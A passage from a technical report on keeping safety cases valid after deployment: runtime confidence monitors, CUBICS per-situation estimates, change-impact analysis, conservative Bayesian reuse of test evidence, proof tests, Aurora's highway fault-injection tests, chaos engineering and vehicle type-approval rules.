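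In the simulation, some cones hid others from the camera and the network missed several of them. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. Considerable uncertainty remained during a short night-time run with little data.

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because they value a quick response more than an exact posterior. As a result, belief is no longer an estimate of how often the network succeeds, so engineers can't multiply it by a fault rate. It also depends on the order of events, because a violation last week leaves belief lower than the same violation followed by a year of good results. Frequent small violations are also a problem. If one frame in every ten were bad, each group of ten would bring a penalty, and with the simple transfer used above, belief would eventually fall towards zero even though the network's performance had never changed.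 The threshold therefore has to allow for the failures that the claim permits.

This makes the rule more convincing as an alarm than as a measurement. Herd and Heinemann describe it as complementary to Denney and Pai's approach and recommend acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. Their rule also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when the same hidden cone stays in view for several seconds.

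A more practical problem is that the monitor needs the true number of cones. The simulator supplied this number, but a vehicle on a real road would not have it. Injection partly avoids the problem because engineers who remove the lidar data know exactly when they did it and what the truck should have done next.

### Estimating each situation separately

A single success rate can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. *CUBICS*, another method from the Fraunhofer institute, divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate estimate for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested it on a neural network that looks for people and other objects in images from the BDD100K driving dataset. These are some of their results for people:

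| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The foggy images contain fewer than one in 1,000 of the people, so they hardly affect the overall figure. The poor result in fog is unlikely to be bad luck. If the network found 65 per cent of people in fog, the probability of finding five or fewer out of 22 would be less than one in 10,000. That calculation treats the 22 people as independent, though, and several of them may appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues would respond to the result by restricting use in fog or collecting more data there.

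CUBICS updates each estimate in the ordinary Bayesian way, by adding counts. A failure in fog changes the estimate for fog but not the one for clear daylight. If the situation is uncertain, the system divides the evidence by probability. For example, with an 80 per cent probability of rain, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The sudden penalty in Herd and Heinemann's rule would react faster to a new defect, but it wouldn't show that the defect appears only in fog.

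The table suggests adding injection runs in fog rather than in clear daylight. CUBICS also keeps its estimates of how often each situation occurs separate from its estimates of performance, so injected runs can update the performance estimates alone.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The number of situations multiplies with every condition added, so many would have almost no data. The method never discounts old evidence, so its estimates can become overconfident as performance drifts. It also can't assess a situation that nobody defined, just as a coverage estimate can't account for a fault outside the fault model.

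### Using counter-arguments to choose monitors

All these calculations depend on engineers measuring the right things. To choose what to measure, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, go through the safety argument and ask what could happen in operation to cast doubt on each claim. As Herd and Heinemann describe the method, each such challenge needs counter-evidence that a monitor could observe and a trigger for deciding that the claim may have failed.

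Safety engineers call these challenges defeaters, and they include the rebuttals and undercutting challenges that Hawkins wants developers to raise against their own argument. The frozen lidar with new timestamps is a defeater for the claim that the truck detects the loss of its lidar within a second. The counter-evidence would be a lidar image that stays the same while the wheels are turning, so the engineers need a monitor that compares the image with the wheels' motion.

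In a purely qualitative argument, a defeater either refutes the claim or does not, so a test result cannot lower confidence slightly, for example from 0.75 to 0.714. This limitation matters little when a frozen lidar goes undetected, because engineers need to fix the monitor whatever the new probability is. Numerical methods are more useful for claims that tolerate occasional failures, where one failure proves little and someone has to decide how many are too many.

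The monitors can fail too, so a year without SPI violations is good news only if the SPI would have shown a violation had one occurred. Herd and Heinemann mention an argument pattern by Ratiu and colleagues (2024) that adds "meta-SPIs", which check whether the SPIs are still adequate. Engineers can test meta-SPIs by fault injection, like any other monitor.

### Who acts on a failed claim

Once a claim fails, the system may have to restrict itself before anyone has time to investigate. Suppose an injection shows that the truck now takes five seconds to detect the loss of its front lidar instead of one. Braking still begins 0.8 seconds after detection. With 150 metres of visible road and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a safe speed v must satisfy

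v²/6 + 5.8v ≤ 150

which limits v to about 17 metres per second, or 62 km/h. The operator could automatically restrict the fleet to 60 km/h, at which the truck still stops in time, while engineers look for the cause. This works only because someone calculated the limit beforehand and confirmed that the truck would obey it.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar mechanism in its example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes a first threshold, and at a second it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both states it ignores commands from its operator, so nobody can hastily override the restriction.

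A person then has to work out whether the problem lies in the truck, the injector or the claim itself. Denney and colleagues provide rules for this review based on the target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of the accident. If a barrier performs worse than expected but the overall risk remains below the target, the organisation can improve the barrier or accept the risk. If the risk exceeds the target, it should stop operating the system and redesign it. If accidents become more frequent even though all the causes and barriers perform as well as expected or better, Denney and colleagues conclude that the design is incomplete, since something outside the model must be causing the accidents.

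The rules also cover the case where everything performs better than expected. The design may then be more cautious than it needs to be. Relaxing it may be justified, but this is also how practical drift begins. It therefore seems sensible to let software tighten a restriction on its own but require a person's approval to loosen it.

Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators to follow the SPIs continuously, while regulators may prefer periodic summaries and a record of how the operator handled each violation. Engineers can use the same data to decide what to test or retrain.

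Finally, someone has to revise the argument. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework, a violated assumption or a confidence score below a threshold, such as 0.95, reopens the claim. Engineers then classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain and plan new evidence according to its cost and the claim's importance to safety. Automatic tools handle low-impact claims, and people handle high-stakes ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that regenerates arguments during design, and the runtime part is still a proposal. This is typical of the field. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper about robots that work alongside people, notes that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce.

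A safety case is difficult to revise because its parts depend on one another. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change requires many others. If the operator keeps the 60 km/h limit instead of repairing the lidar monitor, the claim about stopping is true again. But a truck at 60 km/h on a motorway is a hazard to the faster traffic behind it. The hazard log needs a new entry, the operational design domain may have to exclude some roads, and the braking tests at 90 km/h no longer match the truck's operating speed.

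## How can fault injection continue after a system enters service?

A fault injection result describes one version of a system under the conditions of the test. Once the system is in service, both the system and its operating conditions change. An operator who wants to keep relying on the result has to work out which changes affect it, then repeat the affected tests without endangering anyone.

### What makes a result expire

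Software releases are the most obvious cause of outdated evidence. An update that lengthens the lidar monitor's waiting time, as in the earlier example, invalidates all previous measurements of detection time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about AI systems with physical bodies, warns that a claim can lapse "without an obvious failure". The causes it lists include firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, different payloads, network changes and new users.

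A replacement part can fail differently from the original even when the model and part number are the same. For example, a new lidar may come with newer firmware that repeats the last image after a crash, whereas the old unit stopped sending data. The truck's monitor may not detect this new fault.

Wear changes the system without leaving any record of a change. Suppose worn brakes reduce the truck's deceleration from 3 to 2.7 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, it then needs about 116 metres to stop instead of 104. That leaves 34 of the 150 visible metres for detection and reaction, which cuts the time limit from 1.8 seconds to 1.4. A truck that still begins to brake after 1.6 seconds used to meet the limit but is now too slow.

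The operating domain can change while the truck stays on the same roads. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats one city in winter and in summer as two domains, because rain, darkness and glare occur at different rates. An accident can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to inject. The old results are then still correct, but they no longer cover all the known faults.

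To spot an expired result, engineers need to know exactly what they tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for timestamps on evidence and automatic tracing to earlier versions of the system. The record of an injection campaign should include the versions of the software, firmware and hardware, as well as those of the injector and simulator, since an update to either tool can change the results.

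### From a change to the affected tests

In change-impact analysis, engineers start from the changed part, find the claims that depend on it, and then the evidence behind those claims. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each element of the safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise".

Suppose a release gives the truck a new lidar monitor that also compares successive images, so that it can detect a frozen lidar. The marks might be:

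| Element of the safety case | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking trials on wet roads | Reuse | The release doesn't affect the brakes or tyres |
| Detection time for a silent lidar | Recheck | The monitor is new |
| Delay between alarm and brake command | Recheck | The new monitor takes processor time from the brake software |
| Definition of "loss" in the detection claim | Revise | It now has to include frozen images |

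The delay between alarm and brake command is the easiest of these to miss, because nobody changed the brake software and its code doesn't refer to the monitor. Their only connection is a shared processor. Several methods of impact analysis follow recorded links between the system and the safety case, so they will miss a dependency that nobody recorded. An engineer who knows the hardware or a test of the complete system may catch it.

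Engineers can do some of this planning before any change arises. Abeywickrama and colleagues label each piece of evidence at design time with the estimated cost of replacing it. After a change, engineers add a plan that specifies whether to replace the evidence with a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Injection campaigns would fit the same scheme, with their cost depending mainly on the number of runs and the test bench.

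*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the whole system when a change affects its body, physical capabilities, core behaviour or people's exposure to hazards. Retraining a learned component often affects core behaviour. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, says the safety argument should never be invalid after deployment, so the affected tests have to finish before the release is deployed.

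### Rerunning campaigns at each release

The 2,995 runs that support a claim of 0.999 coverage take ten days on one test bench. Repeating them for a release every two weeks would mean that this single claim occupied the bench for most of the year.

Joshi, Singh and colleagues (2024) offer a way in *FastFlip* to repeat only part of a campaign. They study silent errors, in which a flipped bit in a processor register corrupts a program's output without any visible sign. They divide the program into sections, flip bits in each section separately, and estimate how much each section magnifies errors from earlier sections. They combine the injection results with these estimates to work out how an error in any section affects the final output. In one matrix calculation, an error from the first section could grow by a factor of up to about 4,175 before the end, while an error from the last section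 could not grow.

When a programmer changes one section of a program, Joshi and colleagues inject new errors only into that section and any later ones whose input has changed. They tested this method on two modifications to each of five programs. On average it was 3.2 times faster than repeating the whole analysis, and it was almost as good at choosing which instructions to protect.

A control loop is harder to divide up because its outputs affect its later inputs. If a release changes how hard the truck brakes, the truck's position changes, and so does everything the lidar measures afterwards. Engineers can still separate out tests that don't depend on the vehicle's movement, such as replaying recorded data to check how quickly the monitor notices missing messages. But to support the claim that the truck stops in time, they have to test the whole loop.

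A regression campaign also needs some new faults each time. If engineers reuse the same 3,000 faults and repair whatever fails, the truck will eventually pass all of them, and the perfect score will be weak evidence of how it handles other faults. It makes sense to keep a fixed set of every fault that once caused a failure, to check whether old defects have returned, and to draw a fresh random sample to estimate coverage. An occasional full campaign can catch effects that the impact analysis missed.

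### How much past evidence carries over

After a change, engineers often either keep all the earlier evidence or discard it. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. The assessor states only a few beliefs, then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with them gives the lowest confidence in the claim. An ordinary Bayesian analysis instead requires the assessor to specify a complete prior, which is hard to justify.

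Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to a vehicle whose version A has driven many miles without a fatality before version B replaces it. The assessor has a confidence θ that version A meets an engineering goal, a failure probability of at most ε, and a confidence φ that version B is no worse than version A. The claim is that version B's failure probability is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After a successes of version A and b successes of version B, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is very nearly

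G/(G + H + J)

where

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

J = (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ

G represents the case in which both versions meet the goal, and H the case in which both fail with probability p. J represents the case in which a nearly perfect version A is followed by a version B that fails with probability p. Successes of version A don't reduce J, because a nearly perfect version A would also succeed, so only tests of version B can rule that case out.

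In their example, Zhao and colleagues want 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that version A is a hundred times better than human drivers, so version A needs 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than version A, version B needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. Version B can need more miles than version A did because the assessor had a strong belief about version A's quality and has only a weaker, indirect one about version B's.

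The same formula applies to injected faults. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old truck software handled all of its 2,995 faults, and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the new release mishandles at most one in 1,000. They were 90 per cent confident from the start that the old software mishandled at most one in 10,000. If they are 99 per cent confident that the new release is no worse, they need no new runs. At 95 per cent they need about 560, and at 90 per cent about 1,350. The saving depends heavily on φ, so the engineers need good reasons for its value, such as an impact analysis showing that the release barely affects the monitor.

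More evidence about the old version can increase the number of new tests needed. With 30,000 earlier successes instead of 2,995, and φ still at 95 per cent, the engineers would need about 3,460 new tests instead of 560. A system that mishandles one fault in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row. Such a record therefore suggests that the old software was nearly perfect, and the result of the calculation depends mainly on the remaining doubt about the new release. In practice, the engineers would probably reconsider their original beliefs before running that many tests.

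Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a change of season with the system unchanged. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of driving in summer and 14 per cent in winter. They also assume some initial confidence in the system's safety in each season separately. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The method wouldn't help an operator moving from summer to winter, because the operator would have no reason to believe that the new conditions are at least as safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave combined changes of season and software to future work.

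Repairs raise a similar problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright (1997) that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Suppose engineers want a 95 per cent probability that the truck handles the next 100 faults, and they begin with the uniform prior Beta(1, 1). They need 1,899 successes if there is no failure and 3,848 in total if there is one. Even if the failure comes on the last planned run, they need 1,950 more successes, slightly more than the 1,899 they would need if they started again.

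The number of runs needed after a failure depends on the criterion. For a coverage of 0.999, starting again under the zero-failure rule takes 2,995 more runs, while counting the failure takes about 4,740 runs in total, including those already done. Starting again is therefore stricter if the failure came after about run 1,745. A cautious team can work out both numbers and use the larger.

All of these calculations depend on good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can intervene when a vehicle plans a dangerous move. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If the log counts failures without distinguishing the two types, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be conservative. Logs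 from normal driving are also hard to interpret, because a safe stop after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. Injected faults largely avoid that difficulty, but their records still need to distinguish false alarms from missed faults.

### Proof tests of industrial shutdown systems

Industrial plants provide the simplest calculation of how often to repeat a test. A chemical plant may have a valve that shuts off a pipe when the pressure gets too high. The valve can stay open for years, so nobody would notice if it stuck. Technicians therefore run a proof test from time to time, in which they simulate a high pressure reading and check that the valve closes.

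Suppose dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and the technicians test every T hours. At a time t after a successful test, the probability that the valve has stuck is about λt. Averaged over the whole interval, this gives

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds while λT is small. The table shows the result for λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, first for tests that reveal every dangerous fault and then for tests that reveal 90 per cent of them. In the second case, the other faults remain until the system is overhauled, which happens every ten years.

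| Test interval | Share of faults revealed | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Monthly | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monthly | 90% | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Daily | 90% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |

The incomplete monthly test gives a worse result than the complete yearly one. The tenth of the faults that the monthly test misses contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, and running the same test more often can't reduce that. For example, technicians who check only that a valve moves will never discover that it leaks when closed. Adding a yearly leak test would help more than repeating the movement test every day.

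In a proof test, technicians simulate a dangerous condition in the plant to look for faults that have developed on their own, whereas in fault injection, engineers introduce the fault and observe the response. One test can serve as both when the mechanism being tested exists to handle faults. The truck's lidar monitor exists to detect the loss of the lidar, so injecting that loss every month also proof-tests the monitor. As with the valve, repeating the test more often won't show whether the monitor detects a frozen lidar.

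The formula assumes that faults arise at random and at a constant rate, which is reasonable for a sticking valve. But a software defect arrives on the release date and affects every truck at once, so engineers should look for it before then rather than wait for the next monthly test.

### Aurora's tests on public highways

Aurora has published an unusually concrete description of injecting faults into trucks in traffic. All the details come from the company itself. According to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022), it tested its fault management system in simulation and on closed tracks, then began testing on Texas highways in June 2022. A test went as follows:

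1. One of two operators in the truck cut off the data from a sensor.
2. The monitoring software noticed that data from the front centre lidar was missing.
3. The fault management system judged that the loss could be a critical safety risk and chose a response.
4. The truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down and looked for a place to pull over.
5. It moved onto a sufficiently wide shoulder and stopped.
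6. The operator confirmed that the test had succeeded, took control and merged back onto the highway.

Aurora said that its trucks completed "dozens" of these tests every day and that the results supported its safety case. At 40 a day, the company would reach 2,995 runs in about 11 weeks. Those runs would support a coverage figure only if they met the usual conditions, including a representative mix of faults and an unchanged system. Aurora didn't publish the mix, the number of failures or the detection times, saying only that the software detected the loss "immediately". The tests are good evidence that the whole sequence can work in real traffic, but outsiders can't calculate how reliably it works.

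By early 2023, the tests could also cover what happens after the truck stops. In Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023), a remote specialist receives a description of the fault, checks that the truck has stopped safely and tries to resolve the problem. The truck then verifies its own condition and merges back into traffic by itself. This adds more to test, such as the claim that the truck won't set off again with a fault the specialist wrongly believes is resolved.

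Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, written shortly before the company's driverless launch, describes a system that matches each failed health check to a predetermined response and can prevent the truck from starting a trip in autonomous mode. Where possible, the truck now leaves the highway and stops at a preselected place nearby instead of on the shoulder. This probably makes the final stop safer, but the truck has to drive farther with the fault, so the 2022 results for a quick stop on the shoulder wouldn't fully support the new response.

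The chapter on safety performance indicators lists faults, the system's responses and its reaction times among the data that Aurora may use. The company watches for changes in rates, because one instance of hard braking may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate calls for an investigation. Aurora says it computes its indicators from all its testing and development, so injected faults could contribute to them. But neither this chapter nor the one on fault management mentions fault injection or gives thresholds, so it is unclear whether Aurora still injects faults on public roads.

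According to the same document, Aurora tracks the versions of its own software and of other companies' sensor firmware, and allows only tested and approved changes into a release for its trucks. If the system fails to meet a requirement in testing, the company's Safety Review Board can have the risk removed or reduced, or can accept it. Outsiders would learn more about the safety case from the list of accepted risks than from the number of successful tests.

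### Chaos engineering

Software companies deliberately cause faults in systems that customers are using, a practice they call chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, describes the purpose as finding problems before they grow into outages. Netflix pioneered the practice with Chaos Monkey, a tool that switches off the company's servers at random.

Engineers begin an experiment by choosing a measure of normal behaviour, such as the number of videos that start each second. They then state a hypothesis, for example that this number will stay within its usual range if one server stops. They inject the fault into a small part of the system to limit what they call the blast radius, and compare the result with the hypothesis. An abort rule, set in advance, ends the experiment if the measure strays too far from normal.

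Even software engineers disagree about injecting faults into live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviews advice from practitioners, some of whom argue that a test environment can't reproduce real loads, while others recommend using a separate copy of the system to protect customers. The review concludes that live experiments are generally preferable if engineers can control the injection. This condition is much harder to meet with a truck, because ending an injection that disrupts lidar data doesn't undo a collision it has already caused.

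In *Chaos Engineering for Enhanced Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Konstantinou, Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2021) propose using chaos engineering in industrial plants. Their example uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with 41 sensors and 12 actuators. They hypothesize that the yield of one product will stay within acceptable limits despite faults such as a failed sensor, a restarted controller and delayed messages. In one scenario, heavy network traffic delays the sensor readings without any connection appearing to fail, so the reactor gets too hot and the yield drops. They describe this experiment but report no results from it.

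They prefer overall measures such as yield to technical ones such as temperature. Yield may be a good measure for the hypothesis, but it would make a poor abort rule. In the model, the reactor's normal temperature limit is 150 °C, and the plant shuts down at 175 °C. For pressure, the two limits are only about 4 per cent apart, at 2,895 and 3,000 kilopascals. An experiment should end as soon as either reading passes its normal limit, or earlier if it is rising quickly, whatever the yield. Konstantinou and colleagues don't set an explicit abort rule, but they require operators to be able to return each component to a known steady state. Cooling an overheated reactor could take much longer than restarting a router, which may take a minute.

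Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, also insist that any deliberate disturbance of industrial equipment stay within safety limits. Using data from an industrial control test bed, they measured how far readings strayed from normal. Readings taken during simulated attacks were 7.4 times as likely as normal ones to exceed a threshold that 95 per cent of baseline readings stay below. A threshold like this could help to test a hypothesis about normal behaviour, but it would be inconvenient as a rule for aborting an experiment because about one normal reading in 20 would trigger it.

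Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that experiments on a working plant are too risky and recommend hardware-in-the-loop tests instead. They keep the discipline of chaos engineering, particularly stating a hypothesis in advance, but not the use of a live system, which originally set the method apart.

### The hazard a test adds

Even a routine proof test can make a plant less safe. Suppose technicians have to disable the shutdown valve for two hours during each test. The valve is then unavailable for a fraction 2/T of the time, and the average probability of failure on demand becomes

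λT/2 + 2/T

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests give 4.6 × 10⁻³ and monthly tests 3.1 × 10⁻³. The best interval is about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, which gives 2.0 × 10⁻³. Testing more often than that does more harm than good. Technicians can also forget to reconnect the valve. If they forget once in 1,000 tests, and only the next test reveals it, this adds 10⁻³ however often they test.

The added risk can be much larger for a driverless fleet. The thousand trucks in the earlier example lose about 150 lidars a year through ordinary faults. Injecting a lidar loss into every truck once a month would add 12,000 losses a year. If the trucks handle 99.9 per cent of losses, they would mishandle about 12 injected losses a year, compared with one natural loss every six or seven years. If all these tests took place in motorway traffic, they would create far more danger than the natural faults do.

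The operator can get most of the information with many fewer tests. Engineers can look for a defect in a software release on one truck at a test track, because the defect is the same in every truck. The operator has to check each truck for problems that affect only that vehicle, such as a corroded connector, but can do so in the depot. Testing a parked truck reveals little about braking, but it can show whether that truck's monitor still raises an alarm within a second.

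Live injection is hard to justify when the mechanism under test is the last protection against serious harm. In Aurora's 2022 tests, an operator could take over if the truck responded badly. With no one on board, the same injection would expose other road users to the failure that the engineers were trying to rule out. Live injection is also hard to justify when engineers can't withdraw the fault before it causes harm, or when a safer test would provide the same evidence. Injecting a low-consequence fault, such as the loss of one of two front lidars with overlapping views, may still be acceptable on a quiet road if the truck has already passed the test elsewhere.

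### Substitutes for live injection

In a redundant system, engineers can take one channel offline and inject faults into it while the others keep working. The reactor protection systems in the NRC study had four channels, any two of which could trigger a shutdown. Suppose each channel independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. With all four in service, the system fails only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With one channel offline, the system fails if two of the remaining three fail, which raises the probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

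Technicians can avoid this increase by making the offline channel vote for a shutdown throughout the test. One more vote then shuts down the reactor, and the system fails only if all three remaining channels fail, a probability of 10⁻⁹. But a single false alarm would also shut it down. In either arrangement, a shared cause could defeat several channels at once, and testing them one at a time won't reveal it.

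Planned shutdowns allow tests that would be too dangerous during operation. Engineers can cut a shared power supply, close a valve fully and check it for leaks. But shutdowns may be years apart, and a valve that closes easily in an empty, cold pipe may stick against hot fluid at full pressure. Engineers should therefore include the plant's condition during the test in the injection record.

Another option is to run a second copy of the controller that receives the same sensor data as the real one but can't move the truck. Engineers remove the lidar data from the copy's input only, so the real controller keeps driving. This tests whether the controller detects the missing data in real traffic and weather, with real sensor noise. It can't show whether the truck would stop in time, because the copy's commands never reach the brakes.

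A digital twin lets engineers see how a system would move after a fault. It is a simulation of one particular system that engineers update with measurements from that system. The twin of a truck would include its current software, brake wear and load. Engineers could take a recorded journey, remove the lidar data at a chosen moment and let the simulated truck respond. They could repeat the same fault before and after a repair. Flowerday and colleagues point out that such a comparison is often infeasible in a plant with only one physical system, unless the operators have a twin, a separate control system or a configuration they can reverse.

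A digital twin contains only what its builders measured or thought to include. If nobody has noticed that a connector is corroding, the twin still models it as undamaged. Konstantinou and colleagues want independent confirmation that any weakness found in a partly simulated system also exists in the real one. A weakness that exists only in the real system is more dangerous and harder to find.

Engineers can replay each of the fleet's 150 lidar losses a year in the twin and compare the simulated detection time and stopping distance with what the truck actually did. If the simulated truck stops in 140 metres and the real one needed 148, the engineers should find the reason before using the twin to test the next release.

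## What do standards and regulators require?

A rule can impose three separate duties on the makers or operators of an automated system: to inject faults before approval, to keep a safety case, and to keep gathering evidence once the system is in service. The main rules for vehicles, industrial plants and machine-learning systems combine these duties in different ways. None of them explicitly requires fault injection to continue once a system is in service. The nearest equivalent is the periodic proof test in the process industries.

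The rules also differ in legal force. Standards such as ISO 26262 are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator's guidance refers to them. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a vehicle needs type approval, meaning an authority examines the design before the manufacturer can sell vehicles built to it. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead.

### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

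ISO 26262 gives each hazard a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could prevent it. For tests of a safety mechanism's hardware, the 2018 edition recommends fault injection at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. For software unit tests, it highly recommends fault injection only at D.

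Developers choose a suitable combination of the listed methods and can substitute others, even for methods that are "highly recommended", if they justify the choice. A developer could therefore comply at level D without injecting any faults, though an assessor would want a good reason.

The safety case is a firmer requirement. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a UK-based group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, refers to the safety case argument that ISO 26262 requires. ISO 26262 also calls for manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field for safety-related incidents and to analyse the impact of any change. It doesn't call for them to repeat fault injection tests on vehicles that haven't changed.

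UL 4600, the American standard that applies SPIs to self-driving vehicles, is built around the safety case. It requires an independent assessment of the argument and calls for developers to revise the argument when field data contradict a claim. But it doesn't set pass marks or prescribe a fixed series of tests, so a developer who relies on fault injection has to argue that the chosen faults and the number of runs are enough.

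### Failure tests for type approval

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway until they ask the driver to take over. It has been in force since January 2021 and requires a form of fault injection. The approval authority must apply the signals that a faulty unit in the system would produce and check how the system reacts. It must do this for at least one unit but must not test several simultaneous failures.

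By the zero-failure rule, one success supports a coverage of only 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The authority's test is meant only to check that the vehicle behaves as the manufacturer's documents describe, so evidence about coverage has to come from the manufacturer's own campaign. The ban on simultaneous failures also complicates the testing of a lidar and a radar that share a power supply. An authority could cut the supply if it counted the supply as one unit, but it couldn't disable the two sensors separately at the same moment.

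Regulation No. 157 requires a documented safety concept with supporting analysis, which serves much of the purpose of a safety case although it is not called one. Manufacturers must also monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones. A UN working party adopted amendments to the regulation's safety-management provisions in September 2026.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles, including driverless trucks that run between fixed points. Its check on the failure of an individual unit is much the same. The European Commission says these systems are too complex for performance tests alone to be enough, so the manufacturer must also document that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and "during the ADS lifetime". Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities.

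The regulation originally limited each vehicle type to a small series of at most 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March 2026, adds the technical rules needed to lift that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. A car that detects that it has been damaged must go directly to a minimal risk condition. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the parking area or other parts of the operational design domain.

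### The UN's global rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for two nearly identical sets of rules on automated driving systems. The forum administers two treaties with different members, so each treaty needed its own set. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, says that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the first set and approved it unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the second set under a 1998 agreement.

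The first set, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. It enters into force on the day it is adopted, which will be the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals.

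The second set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, already exists but isn't directly binding. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own rules, or to state in writing why it can't.

Both sets of rules require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the drafts, the manufacturer must show through claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the draft sets no single "bright-line" measure of performance.

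This approach leaves most details of a fault injection campaign to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an index of UN vehicle documents, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as required for validation. It also records that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote took a similar approach to failures. Under it, manufacturers would describe how the system responds to a failure, for example with a fallback mode or redundant parts, and document the limitations of each simulation tool. GlobalAutoRegs mentions no prescribed list of faults.

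A guidance document submitted to the forum in November 2026 is meant to explain what evidence is enough. It covers failure situations, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment. A European Commission proposal for the document concerned the word "sufficient" in a paragraph on testing the fallback response. The proposed text encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that it drops references to user numbers and to statistical methods for assessing sample size. The mention of users suggests that the paragraph is about people taking over the driving. If assessors treated hardware faults the same way, a manufacturer could call 50 fault injections sufficient without stating what fault coverage they support.

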